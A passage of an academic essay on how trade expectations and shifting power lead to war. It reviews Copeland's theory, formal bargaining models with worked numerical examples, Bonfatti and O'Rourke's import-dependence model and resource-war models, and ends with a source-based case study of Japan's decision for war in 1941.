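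A harder problem for Copeland's theory is explaining why the partner would trade. Gartzke supposes that both states foresee that trade will make one of them relatively stronger. The other should dislike this prospect, so looking ahead doesn't remove the realist worry about relative gains. Maass similarly asks why the less dependent state would trade at all if doing so helps a rival that will later be better able to resist its demands.

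Copeland replies to Maass that the partner accepts a relative loss in return for leverage. Trade secures the rising state's cooperation for as long as it lasts, and that state may run into domestic trouble and never overtake its partner. This explains why trade might begin, but the leverage works only if the dependent state believes that a cut-off is possible, and the more likely a cut-off seems, the less reason that state has to stay at peace. Fordham adds that the partner may use its leverage to press for concessions and so bring on the conflict itself, which is hard to see in a theory that concentrates on the choices of the more dependent state.

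Patrick Shea, also writing in McAllister and colleagues, asks how far ahead leaders look. Copeland assumes they value the future as much as the present, a discount factor of 1. This assumption matters because patience makes preventive war more likely in Powell's model. Copeland defends it as a simplification that a historian can drop when a government was clearly short-sighted.

Shea also doubts that a cut-off does lasting harm, because a state that falls from 110 units to 85 can reverse its specialisation and return to 100. Copeland replies that its rivals will keep growing in the meantime. If the recovery takes five years and the rivals have by then reached 115, 120 and 130, the state will have lost its relative position even though it has regained its old output. This is a good answer when rivals are growing fast, but a weaker one when every state is growing slowly.

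### Separating expectations from hostility

*Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Snyder's review essay, praises the theory but finds that it leaves open important questions about how to develop and test it. One obvious question is how to measure trade expectations. Morelli and Sonno note that no direct measure exists, and that each side's conduct affects these expectations. Copeland agrees that the leaders can't be surveyed, since most are dead, and prefers to read what they wrote and said at the time. He accepts tariffs as a rough substitute, since a state facing high tariffs probably expects poor trade.

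胡 objects that Copeland's theory treats expectations as a matter of degree, but his historical cases do not. Copeland calls leaders optimistic or pessimistic without saying how pessimistic they must be before they fight, which leaves him a lot of room to fit the theory to each case. Gartzke wants to know more about how leaders form their beliefs. If two governments can look at the same trade and draw different conclusions, then whatever produced those conclusions largely explains war.

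The theory is at serious risk of circularity. A government that plans to attack will expect its trade to be cut off because of those plans, and a historian who finds this expectation in the archives may mistake it for the cause of the attack. 胡, citing Snyder, gives the example of Germany before 1914. Britain was Germany's largest trading partner and was not restricting its trade, so Germany should have had good prospects if it had not provoked others. Copeland, however, thinks German leaders had sound reasons to expect Britain to start favouring trade within its empire.

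To avoid this circularity, a historian needs a source of pessimism that the dependent state did not create, such as the partner's dwindling oil reserves or a revolt in the partner's legislature. The partner's suspicion that the dependent state has designs on another power does not qualify, because the suspicion may well be correct. Morelli and Sonno think researchers can make progress in measuring at least three of the six influences: the partner's reserves, its fear of the dependent state's growth, and that state's relations with other great powers. Of these, only the reserves are clearly independent of the dependent state's behavior.

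### Why a bargain doesn't restore trade

Like uneven growth, poor trade prospects do not by themselves explain war, because the two states could still make a deal that both prefer. In one of Copeland's examples, the partner gains 7 units from trade and would fall 5 units below its starting point after a cut-off, so it would lose 12 by ending trade. Suppose it would accept this loss because slowing the dependent state's growth is worth 20 units a year to it. Its net gain from a cut-off would then be 8, so it would keep trading in return for any yearly payment above that. The dependent state would lose 25 from a cut-off, so both would prefer a payment between 8 and 25 to a cut-off, let alone a war.

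The deal can still fail if neither side can trust the other to keep it. The partner might take this year's payment and stop trading next year, or the dependent state might promise restraint now and use its growth to threaten the partner later. These are commitment problems, and Maass quotes Copeland as calling states' inability to commit to future good behaviour "the primary roadblock to peace".

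According to 胡, however, Copeland thinks that uncertainty about the future goes beyond this. A government can't know who will lead its partner in ten years, or whether some third country will collapse and draw the partner in. But an enforceable contract could bind later leaders and stay in force whatever happened elsewhere. Much of this uncertainty is therefore dangerous only because no such contract exists. The exception is physical scarcity, since no contract can supply oil that has run out.

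Private information could also prevent a deal. A partner may intend to keep trading but be unable to prove it, since a partner planning a cut-off would offer the same assurances. The theory therefore needs one of Fearon's two explanations to show why poor trade prospects lead to war. In Copeland's extreme case of a partner that demands disarmament, that explanation is the commitment problem. If the state disarmed, it would secure trade for the present but could not resist if the partner later raised the price or stopped selling.

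## Models that combine trade with shifting power

Powell's condition for war leaves out trade, and Copeland discusses trade without formally modeling the bargains states could make. The running example can combine the two if A and B could gain from trading with each other. This extension is an illustration and doesn't come from any published model.

### Trade in the running example

As before, A has a 40 per cent chance of winning now, fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, and δ is 0.9. Suppose trade gives each side an extra g = 0.05 per period, and a war would end trade permanently.

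Once A's chance of winning has risen to 80 per cent, it can get 0.64 per period by fighting. But war would end its 0.05 gain from trade, so it will settle for 0.59 of the prize. B then gets the other 0.41 and its own 0.05 from trade, or 0.46 per period. In the first period, A can offer B the whole prize, and B also has its gain from trade. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.05 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.46 = 5.19 to B, more than the 4.8 it can expect from a war. Without trade, A's best offer was worth only 4.24, so B attacked.

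In general, B now fights if

(1 − d)[1 − p + δ(p + Δ)] > 1 + g(1 + δ).

The left side is the same as in Powell's condition, and trade raises the right side above 1. With Δ = 0.4, the left side is 1.056 and the right side is 1.095, so peace holds. Trade worth 0.03 to each side would have been just enough to keep the peace.

Now suppose that trade will end after the first period even if the two sides stay at peace. The right side falls to 1 + g(1 − δ) = 1.005, and B attacks. B trades as much in the first period as before, so an observer who looked only at current trade could not tell the two cases apart.

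Copeland's argument can be put in Powell's terms by supposing that B is unsure whether trade will last. If B thinks it will last with probability q, peace is worth up to 4.29 + 0.9q to B, and B attacks when q is below about 0.57.

A cut-off can also weaken the party that depends on the trade. Suppose A's chance would rise only to 60 per cent if trade continued. The left side is then 0.912, and A and B could keep the peace even without gains from trade. But suppose B's army runs on fuel it buys from A, and losing the fuel would raise A's chance to 80 per cent. If B expects a cut-off after the first period, the left side is again 1.056 and the right side 1.005, so B attacks.

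| Power shift (Δ) | Trade after the first period | Left side | Right side | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Continues | 1.056 | 1.095 | Peace |
| 0.4 | Ends | 1.056 | 1.005 | War |
| 0.2 | No trade at any time | 0.912 | 1 | Peace |
| 0.2, or 0.4 after a cut-off | Ends | 1.056 | 1.005 | War |

In the fuel example, B has good reason to expect A to cut off sales. If A did so, the amount it could get by fighting would rise from 0.48 to 0.64 per period, and this gain is worth much more than the 0.05 it would lose in trade. B would therefore not believe a promise from A to keep selling.

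In these figures, B again keeps everything above A's minimum. If A made all the offers, it would demand more of the prize to offset B's gains from trade, and trade would raise the shift needed to cause war only from about 0.07 to 0.08. Large gains from trade therefore do little to reassure a declining side that expects to lose them in bargaining.

Trade also restrains B less if B can take what it now buys. Suppose its 0.05 comes from a mine that it could capture and keep running if it won a war. The chance of capturing the mine raises the value of a war by 0.3, to 5.1. If A's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent, B attacks unless it thinks trade has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting.

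### A follower that grows faster but becomes weaker

In all these cases the declining side attacks, but Copeland expects a dependent state to be rising quite often. *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2018) shows how a state can grow faster than its rival and still have reason to attack it. Bonfatti and O'Rourke wanted to explain why Japan attacked the United States in 1941, although the usual theory predicts that the established power will attack the one catching up.

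The model has two industrial countries, a leader and a follower, and a third country rich in raw materials. The leader has finished industrialising. The follower is still moving resources out of farming and mining and into industry, so its economy grows faster than the leader's for one period and at the same rate afterwards. During that first period, the follower's own supply of raw materials grows more slowly than the leader's economy, or shrinks. Each unit of output needs one unit of industrial input and one of raw materials, so the follower has to import more and more. The third country sells raw materials at a fixed price and makes no strategic decisions.

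The leader and the follower also dispute a prize in every period, on the same terms as in Powell's model. They begin each period by building armies. The leader then attacks or proposes a division of the prize, and the follower accepts the proposal or goes to war. Each country's chance of winning equals its share of the two armies' combined strength. A country with a more advanced economy gets a stronger army for the same spending.

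Armies need raw materials too, so the follower's strength depends on whether the leader can stop its imports during a war. If the leader can't, the follower's chance of winning equals its share of their combined economy, so catching up always makes it stronger. A follower a quarter of the leader's size wins 20 per cent of the time, and one of equal size wins half the time.

If the leader can impose a blockade, the follower has to equip its army from its own raw materials. Its chance of winning is then proportional to

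√(domestic raw materials × size of its economy relative to the leader's).

Suppose the follower's economy grows by a fifth relative to the leader's while its raw materials fall by half. The product falls to 0.6 of what it was, so a 40 per cent chance of winning drops to about 31 per cent. If its economy had doubled and its raw materials had fallen by only a fifth, its chance would have risen to about 51 per cent. (For simplicity, these figures ignore the growth that both countries share.)

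A blockade also stops imports for civilian industry. Suppose the follower has industrial inputs for 100 units of output but raw materials for only 60, and imports the other 40 at a price of 0.2 units of output each. In a wartime blockade it would lose 32 units, which is the 40 it couldn't produce minus the 8 it would have paid for imports. If its industrial inputs then grow to 120 and its raw materials fall to 50, it would lose 56. The follower's chance of winning against a leader whose economy isn't growing would be the same in both periods, because its gain in size exactly offsets its loss of raw materials. But it would lose much more output by fighting in the second period.

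### When each side attacks

Bonfatti and O'Rourke derive their two main results for wars whose net cost is close to zero. The net cost includes the destruction and any lost trade, minus what both countries save by no longer needing armies once a war has settled the dispute. Concentrating on this case simplifies the mathematics and is enough to show that a war can happen even if it harms the two countries overall, but it doesn't show how large the net cost of such a war could be.

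Proposition 1 covers a leader that can't impose a blockade. The follower then never starts a war, because it expects to grow stronger, and the leader may attack if the follower is catching up fast enough. Let f₁ be the follower's chance of winning now and f₂ its chance in the next period, and let γ be the factor by which the prize grows each period. The leader attacks if

f₁ < δγf₂².

If δγ is 0.95 and the follower starts a quarter as large as the leader, the leader attacks only if the follower would reach about 85 per cent of the leader's size by the next period. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the leader as the declining side.

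Under Proposition 2, the leader can impose a blockade, and either country may attack. The follower attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall far enough, or if the damage a blockade would do to its economy is about to rise far enough. The leader attacks if the follower is catching up so quickly that the follower will be much stronger despite its growing need for imports.

If a blockade would hurt the follower more each year, the follower may attack even when its chance of winning is constant or improving. Its threat of war will be weaker next year because the blockade would do more harm, so the leader will offer it a smaller share of the prize. As in the running example with A making the offers, the follower's gains from trade improve the leader's bargaining position, and the leader can't commit to ignoring this advantage. Even an offer of the whole prize this year may not make up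 for the worse terms later.

According to a corollary, the leader never attacks if the follower's economy catches up no faster, in proportion, than its domestic raw materials fall behind. The result is then either peace or an attack by the follower. If the economy catches up faster, peace, an attack by the follower and an attack by the leader are all possible. Knowing that a country is rising therefore isn't enough to predict which side will attack.

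Bonfatti and O'Rourke describe Copeland's 1996 article as the closest to their own, and say that a formal model lets them derive trade expectations instead of taking them as given. Their follower's fear differs somewhat from that of Copeland's dependent state, which may also expect its partner to stop trading without a war. Bonfatti and O'Rourke assume that the leader never imposes a blockade in peacetime, reasoning that a blockade may itself be an act of war, so the follower can count on its imports while it stays at peace. It attacks because it would lose them in a later war and therefore expects a bad peace.

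### Attacking the supplier

A follower that fears a blockade may also try to conquer the resource-rich country. In an extension of the model, Bonfatti and O'Rourke assume that conquest costs nothing, always succeeds, and gives the follower all the raw materials it needs, but that the follower must still pay the old price for them. This is an unusually pure case of preventive seizure, because the follower gains only secure supplies and would have no reason to attack if the leader couldn't impose a blockade.

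The follower gains from conquering the supplier if its economy is at least as large as the leader's, or if its economy is smaller but its army is severely short of raw materials. A smaller follower with a milder shortage may prefer not to conquer it. Securing the raw materials would lead both the follower and the leader to build larger armies, and the follower might lose more from the arms race than it gained in security.

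The effect of conquest on relations with the leader depends on whether the follower's need for imports is growing faster than its economy is catching up. If the need for imports is growing quickly and the economy is catching up slowly, conquest prevents a war that the follower would otherwise have started against the leader. If the economy is catching up quickly and the need for imports is growing slowly, conquest may cause a war. In that case, the leader attacks because it can no longer blockade the follower, whose rise it would otherwise have tolerated.

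When both countries are growing quickly, the follower would have attacked the leader had it not conquered a source of raw materials. The conquest secures its supplies and makes it a rising power, so the leader attacks it instead. The follower may go ahead with the conquest even though it foresees this, because it would rather fight the leader with its own raw materials than without them. Its fear of a blockade is still the original cause of the war, so knowing which country attacked doesn't settle why they fought.

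If the follower can conquer only part of what it needs, it may attack the supplier first to improve its chances and then attack the leader. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think this sequence best fits Japan's expansion before and during 1941.

### Giving up the power to blockade

The power to cut off trade can harm the side that has it. In the fuel example, B attacks because A could stop the sales, which leaves A with an expected payoff of 3.2. If A could permanently give up its ability to stop them, its chance of winning a war would rise only to 60 per cent, B would stay at peace, and A's expected payoff would be at least 0.05 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.37.

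In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, the leader may similarly gain from giving up the blockade, but only when the follower's need for imports is growing fast and its economy is not catching up too quickly. This would worsen the leader's prospects in any war, so the leader has to weigh that loss against the benefit of avoiding one. If the follower is catching up quickly, giving up the blockade makes no sense, because Proposition 1 implies that the leader would attack and would want the blockade for that war.

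The two propositions cover the case where war's net cost is close to zero, so the benefit of avoiding war is small. Giving up the blockade therefore seems most useful when the net cost is considerably higher. The leader also has to give it up in a way it can't easily reverse. If the leader only promised not to use its navy, the follower would be as worried as before, whereas scrapping the ships would remove the threat at least until the leader could build new ones.

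### The assumptions behind the results

The first important assumption is that only two countries make strategic decisions. A third power might sell raw materials to the follower during a blockade, or attack whichever side won. The labels "leader" and "follower" are also less clear when there are more countries. Bonfatti and O'Rourke point out that Germany before the world wars was a follower compared with Britain but a leader compared with Russia.

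The model also takes growth as given. The follower can't slow its industrialisation, stockpile raw materials or invest in substitutes to avoid the dangerous period. Bonfatti and O'Rourke consider a version in which industry can partly replace raw materials with other inputs. This reduces the effect of a blockade, but the follower can still become weaker unless the two kinds of input are perfect substitutes. They don't model a follower that chooses how dependent to become. Debs and Monteiro's argument about visible weapons programmes suggests that such a follower might choose slower growth if faster growth would lead to war.

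The shift in power lasts only one period, so war happens at once or not at all. Krainin's work on persistent shifts suggests that this would change if the follower took decades to catch up, because the danger could then build slowly.

The assumption most open to question is that the countries can neither divide the power to blockade nor bargain over it. If the leader could hand over this power gradually, it might be able to reassure the follower without giving up its whole advantage. Bonfatti and O'Rourke defend the assumption for navies, because a navy is either dominant or it isn't. They admit that the assumption would be hard to defend if the power to blockade came from owning colonies, which countries can divide in many ways. Their results therefore apply best to control of a single route that everyone has to use.

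Bonfatti and O'Rourke don't claim that the model alone explains any war. They assume that each country is a single rational actor and that the dispute is over one prize. They also say that wars between leading powers are too rare to test their argument statistically.

### Wars over a shrinking resource

The resource-rich country in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model has no influence over what happens to it. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) gives it a larger role. In this model, one country owns a limited stock of a resource and another country buys it. In every period the buyer can arm and invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest, and the buyer captures a larger part if it arms more.

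The buyer's reason to attack depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If the elasticity is below 1, buyers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so they spend more as the resource becomes scarce. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the quantity quadruples the price and doubles total spending. Acemoglu and colleagues cite short-run estimates for oil of between 0.01 and 0.1, and long-run estimates that are higher but still below 1.

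In the first version of the model, many small firms own the resource and sell it at the market price. Each firm ignores that selling a barrel today makes the remaining stock more valuable and an invasion more tempting. If demand is inelastic and the buyer could capture a large enough part of the stock, it will eventually prefer invading to paying.

The firms foresee this, and they would rather sell early than lose their stock in a war. But selling faster makes the resource scarce sooner, which leads to an earlier war. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the unraveling of peace. If nothing limits how fast the firms can extract the resource, the buyer invades in the first period, no matter how much the war would harm the seller's country. With a limit on extraction, the buyer invades later, and the firms extract as much as they can until then.

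As in Copeland's theory, the danger comes from expectations about future trade. Here, though, the buyer can always buy the resource, and it attacks because buying will become too expensive, not because it fears a cut-off. The growing value of the resource can lead to an attack even if the buyer's military strength stays the same. The lack of commitment still matters, because if the buyer could bind itself never to invade, the firms would have no reason to rush their sales, and both countries could be better off.

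In the second version, the seller's government controls the price and the quantity. It can slow extraction so that the resource becomes scarce more gradually, which may prevent a war. If the seller's loss from a war would be infinite, its government always finds terms the buyer will accept.

Government control can also cause a war that would not have happened if trade were left to the market. The government offers the buyer only what it could get by invading, so the buyer has to stay armed to get good terms. To keep the peace, the government must offer terms generous enough to cover the cost of those arms. If demand is inelastic, the buyer arms more heavily as the resource runs down, and the government may eventually prefer war to paying for the build-up.

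The seller could lease its oil fields to the buyer instead, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that this creates another commitment problem, because the seller could later nationalise the fields. The buyer might therefore need an army to protect the lease. They think this army might be smaller than the one needed for an invasion, in which case leasing would still help.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over guano and nitrate deposits. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the revenue from guano, and in 1872 to regulate the industry jointly. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret the failure of these agreements as an important reason for the war. The war fits the model only loosely, because Chile wanted the deposits for revenue, whereas the attacker in the model wants to consume the resource.

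### Trade when neighbours dispute a resource

Trade can also affect how much countries spend on arms when power does not shift and there is no war. In *Trade in the Shadow of Power*, Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011) object that trade theory since Ricardo has assumed that property rights are enforced perfectly and at no cost. In *Trade and insecure resources* (2015), they drop this assumption and model two small neighbouring countries that both claim the same land. Each country's share depends on how much it arms. They compare a world in which neither country trades with one in which both trade with the rest of the world at fixed prices.

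The effect of trade on arming depends on whether the countries import or export goods that need a lot of the disputed land. If they import such goods, trade makes the goods cheaper and the land less valuable, so both countries arm less, which adds to the ordinary gains from trade. If they export them, the land becomes more valuable and both arm more. The disputed resource could also be water. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that a higher world price for Egyptian cotton, which needs a lot of water, makes the flow of the Nile worth more to Egypt.

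For identical exporting countries, the extra spending on arms can exceed the gains from trade when the world price of the export is only moderately above what it would be without trade. At higher prices, the gains are large enough to offset the extra spending.

Even when both countries would be better off without trade, they may not be able to avoid it. A country that refuses to trade while its neighbour trades gives up the gains from trade and still faces a more heavily armed neighbour. At some prices, each country prefers to trade whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At prices closer to the no-trade level, they could also settle on not trading, because neither would want to start trading alone. An agreement to restrict trade could help both countries at these prices, but settling who owns the land would help more, because they could then trade without the extra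 arms.

This result applies to trade with the rest of the world but not to trade between the two rivals. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the global economy*, find that trade between two rivals reduces each one's incentive to arm, because arming affects the prices at which they trade.

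## Japan's decision for war in 1941

On 1 December 1941, Japan's leaders agreed to go to war with the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. Some of them knew how badly the war might go. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) quotes Admiral Yamamoto, who later devised the attack on Pearl Harbor, as predicting in October 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times.

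Bonfatti and O'Rourke discuss three historical episodes and think this one fits their model best. It is also a good case for comparing the theories with what leaders said to each other, because fairly complete records survive of the secret meetings where they decided on war.

### A growing need for imports

According to Bonfatti and O'Rourke, Japan's industrial output grew by an average of 6.7 per cent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 3 per cent in Britain and 1.2 per cent in the United States, where the Depression was severe. Japan had few natural resources, so this growth made it rely more and more on foreign raw materials.

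| Material | Share of its consumption that Japan produced |
| --- | --- |
| Iron ore | 16.7% |
| Crude oil | 20.2% |
| Aluminium | 40.6% |
| Steel | 62.2% |
| Nickel and bauxite | None |

The figures for steel and aluminium make Japan look more self-sufficient than it was, because its steelworks needed foreign ore and scrap and its aluminium plants needed foreign bauxite. The United States was a major source of scrap iron, and in 1936 it supplied two thirds of Japan's oil. Japan was therefore buying materials for its armed forces from a country it might have to fight.

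Bonfatti and O'Rourke draw on a 1987 book by the historian Michael Barnhart, which describes a group of "total war" officers who found Japan's reliance on foreign war materials intolerable. They expected future wars to be long and thought a country that relied on others for these materials would lose. In Barnhart's account, the need for security "became, slowly, an impulse for empire", which led directly to the Pacific War. Planners estimated that if Japan controlled Southeast Asia as well as Manchuria and China, it would have enough of every major strategic material except nickel.

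The officers held this view years before any supplier cut Japan off. Like the follower in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, they feared a blockade in a future war more than the loss of trade in peacetime.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. According to *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton's study of the military side of the decision, the army's programme of expansion became official policy in 1936. It called for a firm position in China and expansion into Southeast Asia, peacefully if possible, for bases and raw materials. In July 1937 Japan moved further into China and found itself in a full-scale war that its military leaders had neither expected nor wanted.

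Japan's army grew from 20 divisions in 1936 to 50 in 1941, and by 1940 its navy was more powerful than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined. But the war in China used up oil and other supplies, and Japan had to import more from the West to keep fighting. The invasion also made Western governments more suspicious of Japan and more willing to help China. The army had wanted an empire partly to make Japan self-sufficient, but the war in China made Japan more dependent on countries that opposed it.

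### From export controls to an oil embargo

The American government considered the war in China a violation of Japan's treaties and wanted all Japanese troops out of China. In July 1940 President Roosevelt gained the power to ban exports of strategic goods, and soon stopped sales of aviation fuel and of scrap iron and steel. *Pacific War Path* describes the ban on scrap iron as a response to Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy that September. Japan had been stockpiling American materials since 1937, so it could manage without these imports for a while.

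Germany's victories in 1940 had weakened the European powers that ruled much of Southeast Asia, a region rich in oil, rubber and bauxite. Japan sought economic concessions from the Dutch East Indies, but the Dutch refused. Japan's armed forces were also preparing to take the region. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics, and by January Japanese pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya while officials in Tokyo printed money for use in Southeast Asia.

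On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders met in an imperial conference, a meeting in the Emperor's presence that approved the most important decisions. They decided to extend Japan's control over Indochina and Thailand while continuing to negotiate with the United States, and to accept the risk of war with Britain and the United States. On 24 July Roosevelt offered to guarantee Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the colony became neutral. Japanese troops entered southern Indochina the next day.

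On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, against the advice of Admiral Stark, his chief of naval operations. Japan could no longer get the dollars it needed to pay for imports. Because Britain and the Netherlands supported the freeze, it amounted to an economic blockade. Roosevelt had not meant to stop all oil sales, but Bonfatti and O'Rourke note that the State Department officials carrying out the policy did so anyway. The total ban took effect at the beginning of August, and Record puts the loss at 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed.

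### How long Japan's leaders thought they had

The American reaction surprised Japan's leaders, according to Morton, and they urgently reviewed how long the country could hold out and how long it could fight. The table lists the main estimates from that summer until the attack.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Admiral Nagano, navy chief of staff, soon after the freeze | Enough oil for the fleet to fight for a year and a half |
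| Suzuki, head of the Planning Board, soon after the freeze | Japan's collapse within two years |
| Suzuki, 6 September | Liquid fuel gone by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use |
| Briefing papers for the conference of 6 September | American navy stronger than Japan's after autumn 1942 |
| General Tojo, prime minister, 5 November | No oil for military use in two years |
| Army and navy, when choosing the date of attack | Attack extremely hazardous by March 1942 |

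Estimates of how long Japan's oil would last range from about ten months to two years. They may be consistent, because some cover all liquid fuel and others only what the armed forces would use. Some army leaders thought there was enough oil to fight a war, while Nagano considered the shortage a reason to reach an agreement with the United States. But no one expected Japan's position to improve.

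The earliest date in the table, March 1942, is the date by which the Americans and British would have completed their defences in the Philippines and Malaya, and it had little to do with oil. The weather mattered too, since the army wanted to conquer Malaya by spring so that it could turn north if the Soviet Union attacked in Manchuria.

### From September to December

On 6 September a second imperial conference decided that Japan would go on negotiating but be ready for war by the end of October. Translations differ on what the conference decided Japan would do if there was no prospect of agreement by early October. In Morton's version, Japan would make up its mind to "get ready for war". In the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*, it would "forthwith decide upon war".

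Prince Konoye, the prime minister, apparently did not take this as a decision for war, but Tojo, then war minister, did. The archive commentary in JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference* supports Tojo's reading, saying that the conference treated war with Britain and the United States as inevitable.

Konoye hoped to settle matters at a meeting with Roosevelt, but the Americans wanted to resolve the main issues first. In late September the army and navy chiefs of staff asked for a decision by 15 October. On 14 October Konoye urged Tojo to give way temporarily over Japan's troops in China to avoid war. Tojo refused, and without his support Konoye had to resign.

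Tojo succeeded him, with instructions from the Emperor to reconsider Japan's policy without regard to the September decision. After more than two weeks of almost continuous meetings, an imperial conference on 5 November reached much the same conclusion as before. Japan would make two more proposals and attack if they failed. The deadline was 25 November, which Japan later extended to 29 November.

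The Americans rejected Japan's last proposal on 26 November. Four days later Konoye asked why Japan could not go without trade and still avoid war, and Tojo replied that this would lead to "gradual impoverishment". On 1 December the final conference voted unanimously for war. Even then, the fleet sailing toward Hawaii was to turn back if the United States accepted Japan's terms.

### Quek's reading of the records

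*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) used the oil embargo to study whether fear of decline affected these decisions. Quek examined the records of the four imperial conferences between July and December and of 37 liaison conferences, where ministers and military chiefs settled their differences. Nobutaka Ike had published translations of these records in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

Quek compared the arguments Japan's leaders made for and against war before the embargo with those they made afterwards. If the commitment problem mattered, the leaders should have started to argue after the embargo that Japan was growing weaker and that the United States could not be trusted to leave a weaker Japan alone. Quek did not try to explain the whole war.

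Most of the discussion at the July conference was about China and the Soviet Union, and nobody proposed a specific plan to attack the United States. Matsuoka, the foreign minister, thought careful diplomacy could avoid a war with the Western powers, and Hara, the president of the Privy Council, concluded that the government and the military both wanted to avoid one.

By September the discussion had shifted to Japan's declining relative strength. On 3 September Nagano opened a seven-hour liaison conference by arguing that Japan was getting weaker while its enemies were getting stronger, so its present chance of winning would disappear. At the imperial conference three days later, the first three speakers, beginning with Konoye, made the same kind of argument. Quek found no competing strategic argument that received similar emphasis. In November, General Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, added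 that the gap in air power would widen rapidly.

The leaders also feared what would happen if Japan made concessions. The briefing papers for the September conference predicted that if it did so for the sake of a temporary peace, a stronger United States would demand more and more, and Japan would end up "prostrate at the feet of the United States". B attacks out of the same fear in the running example.

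Quek found that Japan's leaders worried about the speed of the decline as well as its size, a complication his model had left out. They therefore set a tight deadline for war, which left their diplomats little time. In November Togo, the new foreign minister, complained that there was hardly any room left for manoeuvre. The short deadline may itself have made war more likely, but the records can't establish this, because a state in rapid decline also loses more by waiting. Quek tried to separate the two effects in a small experiment.

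The army had another reason to hurry. Sugiyama expected the Soviet Union and the United States to combine against Japan eventually, and he wanted to finish the southern campaign during the winter, when fighting in the north would be difficult. He too feared that Japan would be worse off later, but his argument would have applied even if Japan had plenty of oil.

The conference records may favour the military's view because an army representative wrote them, though Quek doubts that he would have distorted notes that the army's own high command relied on. Leaders may also have been franker elsewhere. Morton reports that soon after the freeze Nagano told the Emperor he doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory, and advised him to drop the alliance with Germany and come to terms with the United States. By September he was telling colleagues he was confident that Japan had a chance if it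 acted soon. The two statements are compatible, but his doubts don't appear in the conference records.

Other things besides the embargo changed between July and September. Matsuoka, who had wanted to attack the Soviet Union, left the cabinet, and Germany's advance into Russia slowed. These events may partly explain why Japan's leaders turned their attention from the Soviet Union to the United States. They don't explain why the leaders began to count the months until the oil ran out, since there was little reason to do so while the United States was still selling it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the embargo gave Japan's leaders a new reason for war, but it can't show that they would have stayed at peace without it.

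### Oil and American rearmament

The September briefing papers mention both the loss of oil and the growth of American forces. Both seem to have mattered, but the oil embargo best explains why the decision came in the autumn of 1941. Japan's leaders already knew in July that the United States was rearming, and they did not treat this as a reason to attack soon. Quek points out that the American build-up was gradual, whereas the embargo made Japan's decline sudden and unmistakable.

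American rearmament helps explain why restoring the oil might not have been enough to prevent war. If the United States had resumed sales in December 1941, the Japanese navy would still have expected to fall behind after the autumn of 1942. The United States could then have stopped the oil again, when Japan was less able to respond. As in the fuel example of the previous section, the cut-off made an existing shift in power worse, because Japan's forces would run out of fuel while the United States added ships and aircraft.

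American rearmament alone might have led to war a year later, since Japan's navy would still have had reason to fight before it lost its advantage. But Japan offered to call off the attack in return for oil and other concessions, which suggests that its leaders did not think America's growing strength alone made war necessary.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model differs from the case in one important respect, because it rules out a blockade in peacetime. Japan lost its oil while still at peace with the United States, and saw the ban as effectively a declaration of war. The model describes well what the total-war officers feared in the 1930s, but Copeland's theory, which allows for a peacetime cut-off, better explains the timing of the attack.

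Japan's attack combined the two aims of preventive attack described in the first section. Japan wanted to seize the oil, rubber and bauxite of Southeast Asia and go on using them. It bombed Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering, and Record describes the raid as essentially a flanking operation in support of the southern conquest. Japan had no plan to invade the United States.

### Why the two sides could not make a deal

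The terms Japan adopted in September were far from what the United States would accept. Japan wanted Britain and the United States to stop helping China, refrain from strengthening their bases in the Far East, and supply the materials Japan needed. In return, it would not use Indochina as a base against any country except China, would leave Indochina once there was a fair peace in the region, and would guarantee the neutrality of the Philippines. The United States insisted that Japan withdraw from both Indochina and China.

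The two November proposals went a little further. Under Proposal A, Japan would withdraw from Indochina and much of China after signing a peace treaty with the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek. But its troops would stay in some parts of China for a "suitable period", which Japanese officials informally put at about 25 years. The Americans rejected this as too indefinite. Proposal B did not address Japanese troops in China. Japan would leave southern Indochina at once, and the United States would resume trade, supply oil and stay out of Japan's dealings with China.

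American military leaders wanted a temporary agreement. General Gerow, the head of the army's war planning division, argued that even a short peace would let the United States finish its defences in the Philippines and continue to supply Britain. The Japanese feared this, and had warned in their September briefing papers that the Americans and British would use negotiations to gain time. A truce that helped the United States prepare would have moved the balance of power further against Japan. A truce with enough oil to offset that shift would have fuelled the fleet that the United States was preparing to fight.

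Officials in Washington drafted a temporary agreement but never offered it to Japan. Chiang protested bitterly, and Churchill supported him. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, thought Japan was unlikely to accept and did not want to damage Chinese morale for such a small chance of agreement. Roosevelt agreed.

Neither side much trusted the other's promises. Hull thought Proposal B would secure Japan's domination of the Pacific and endanger the United States for decades, and that Japan might begin new conquests at any time. In Tokyo, the foreign minister relayed the German ambassador's warning that the Americans would trick Japan by drawing out the talks. Japan's leaders had also considered attacking the Soviet Union despite their recent neutrality pact. At the July conference, Hara argued that nobody would call such an attack treachery, because the Soviets were notorious for betraying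 others.

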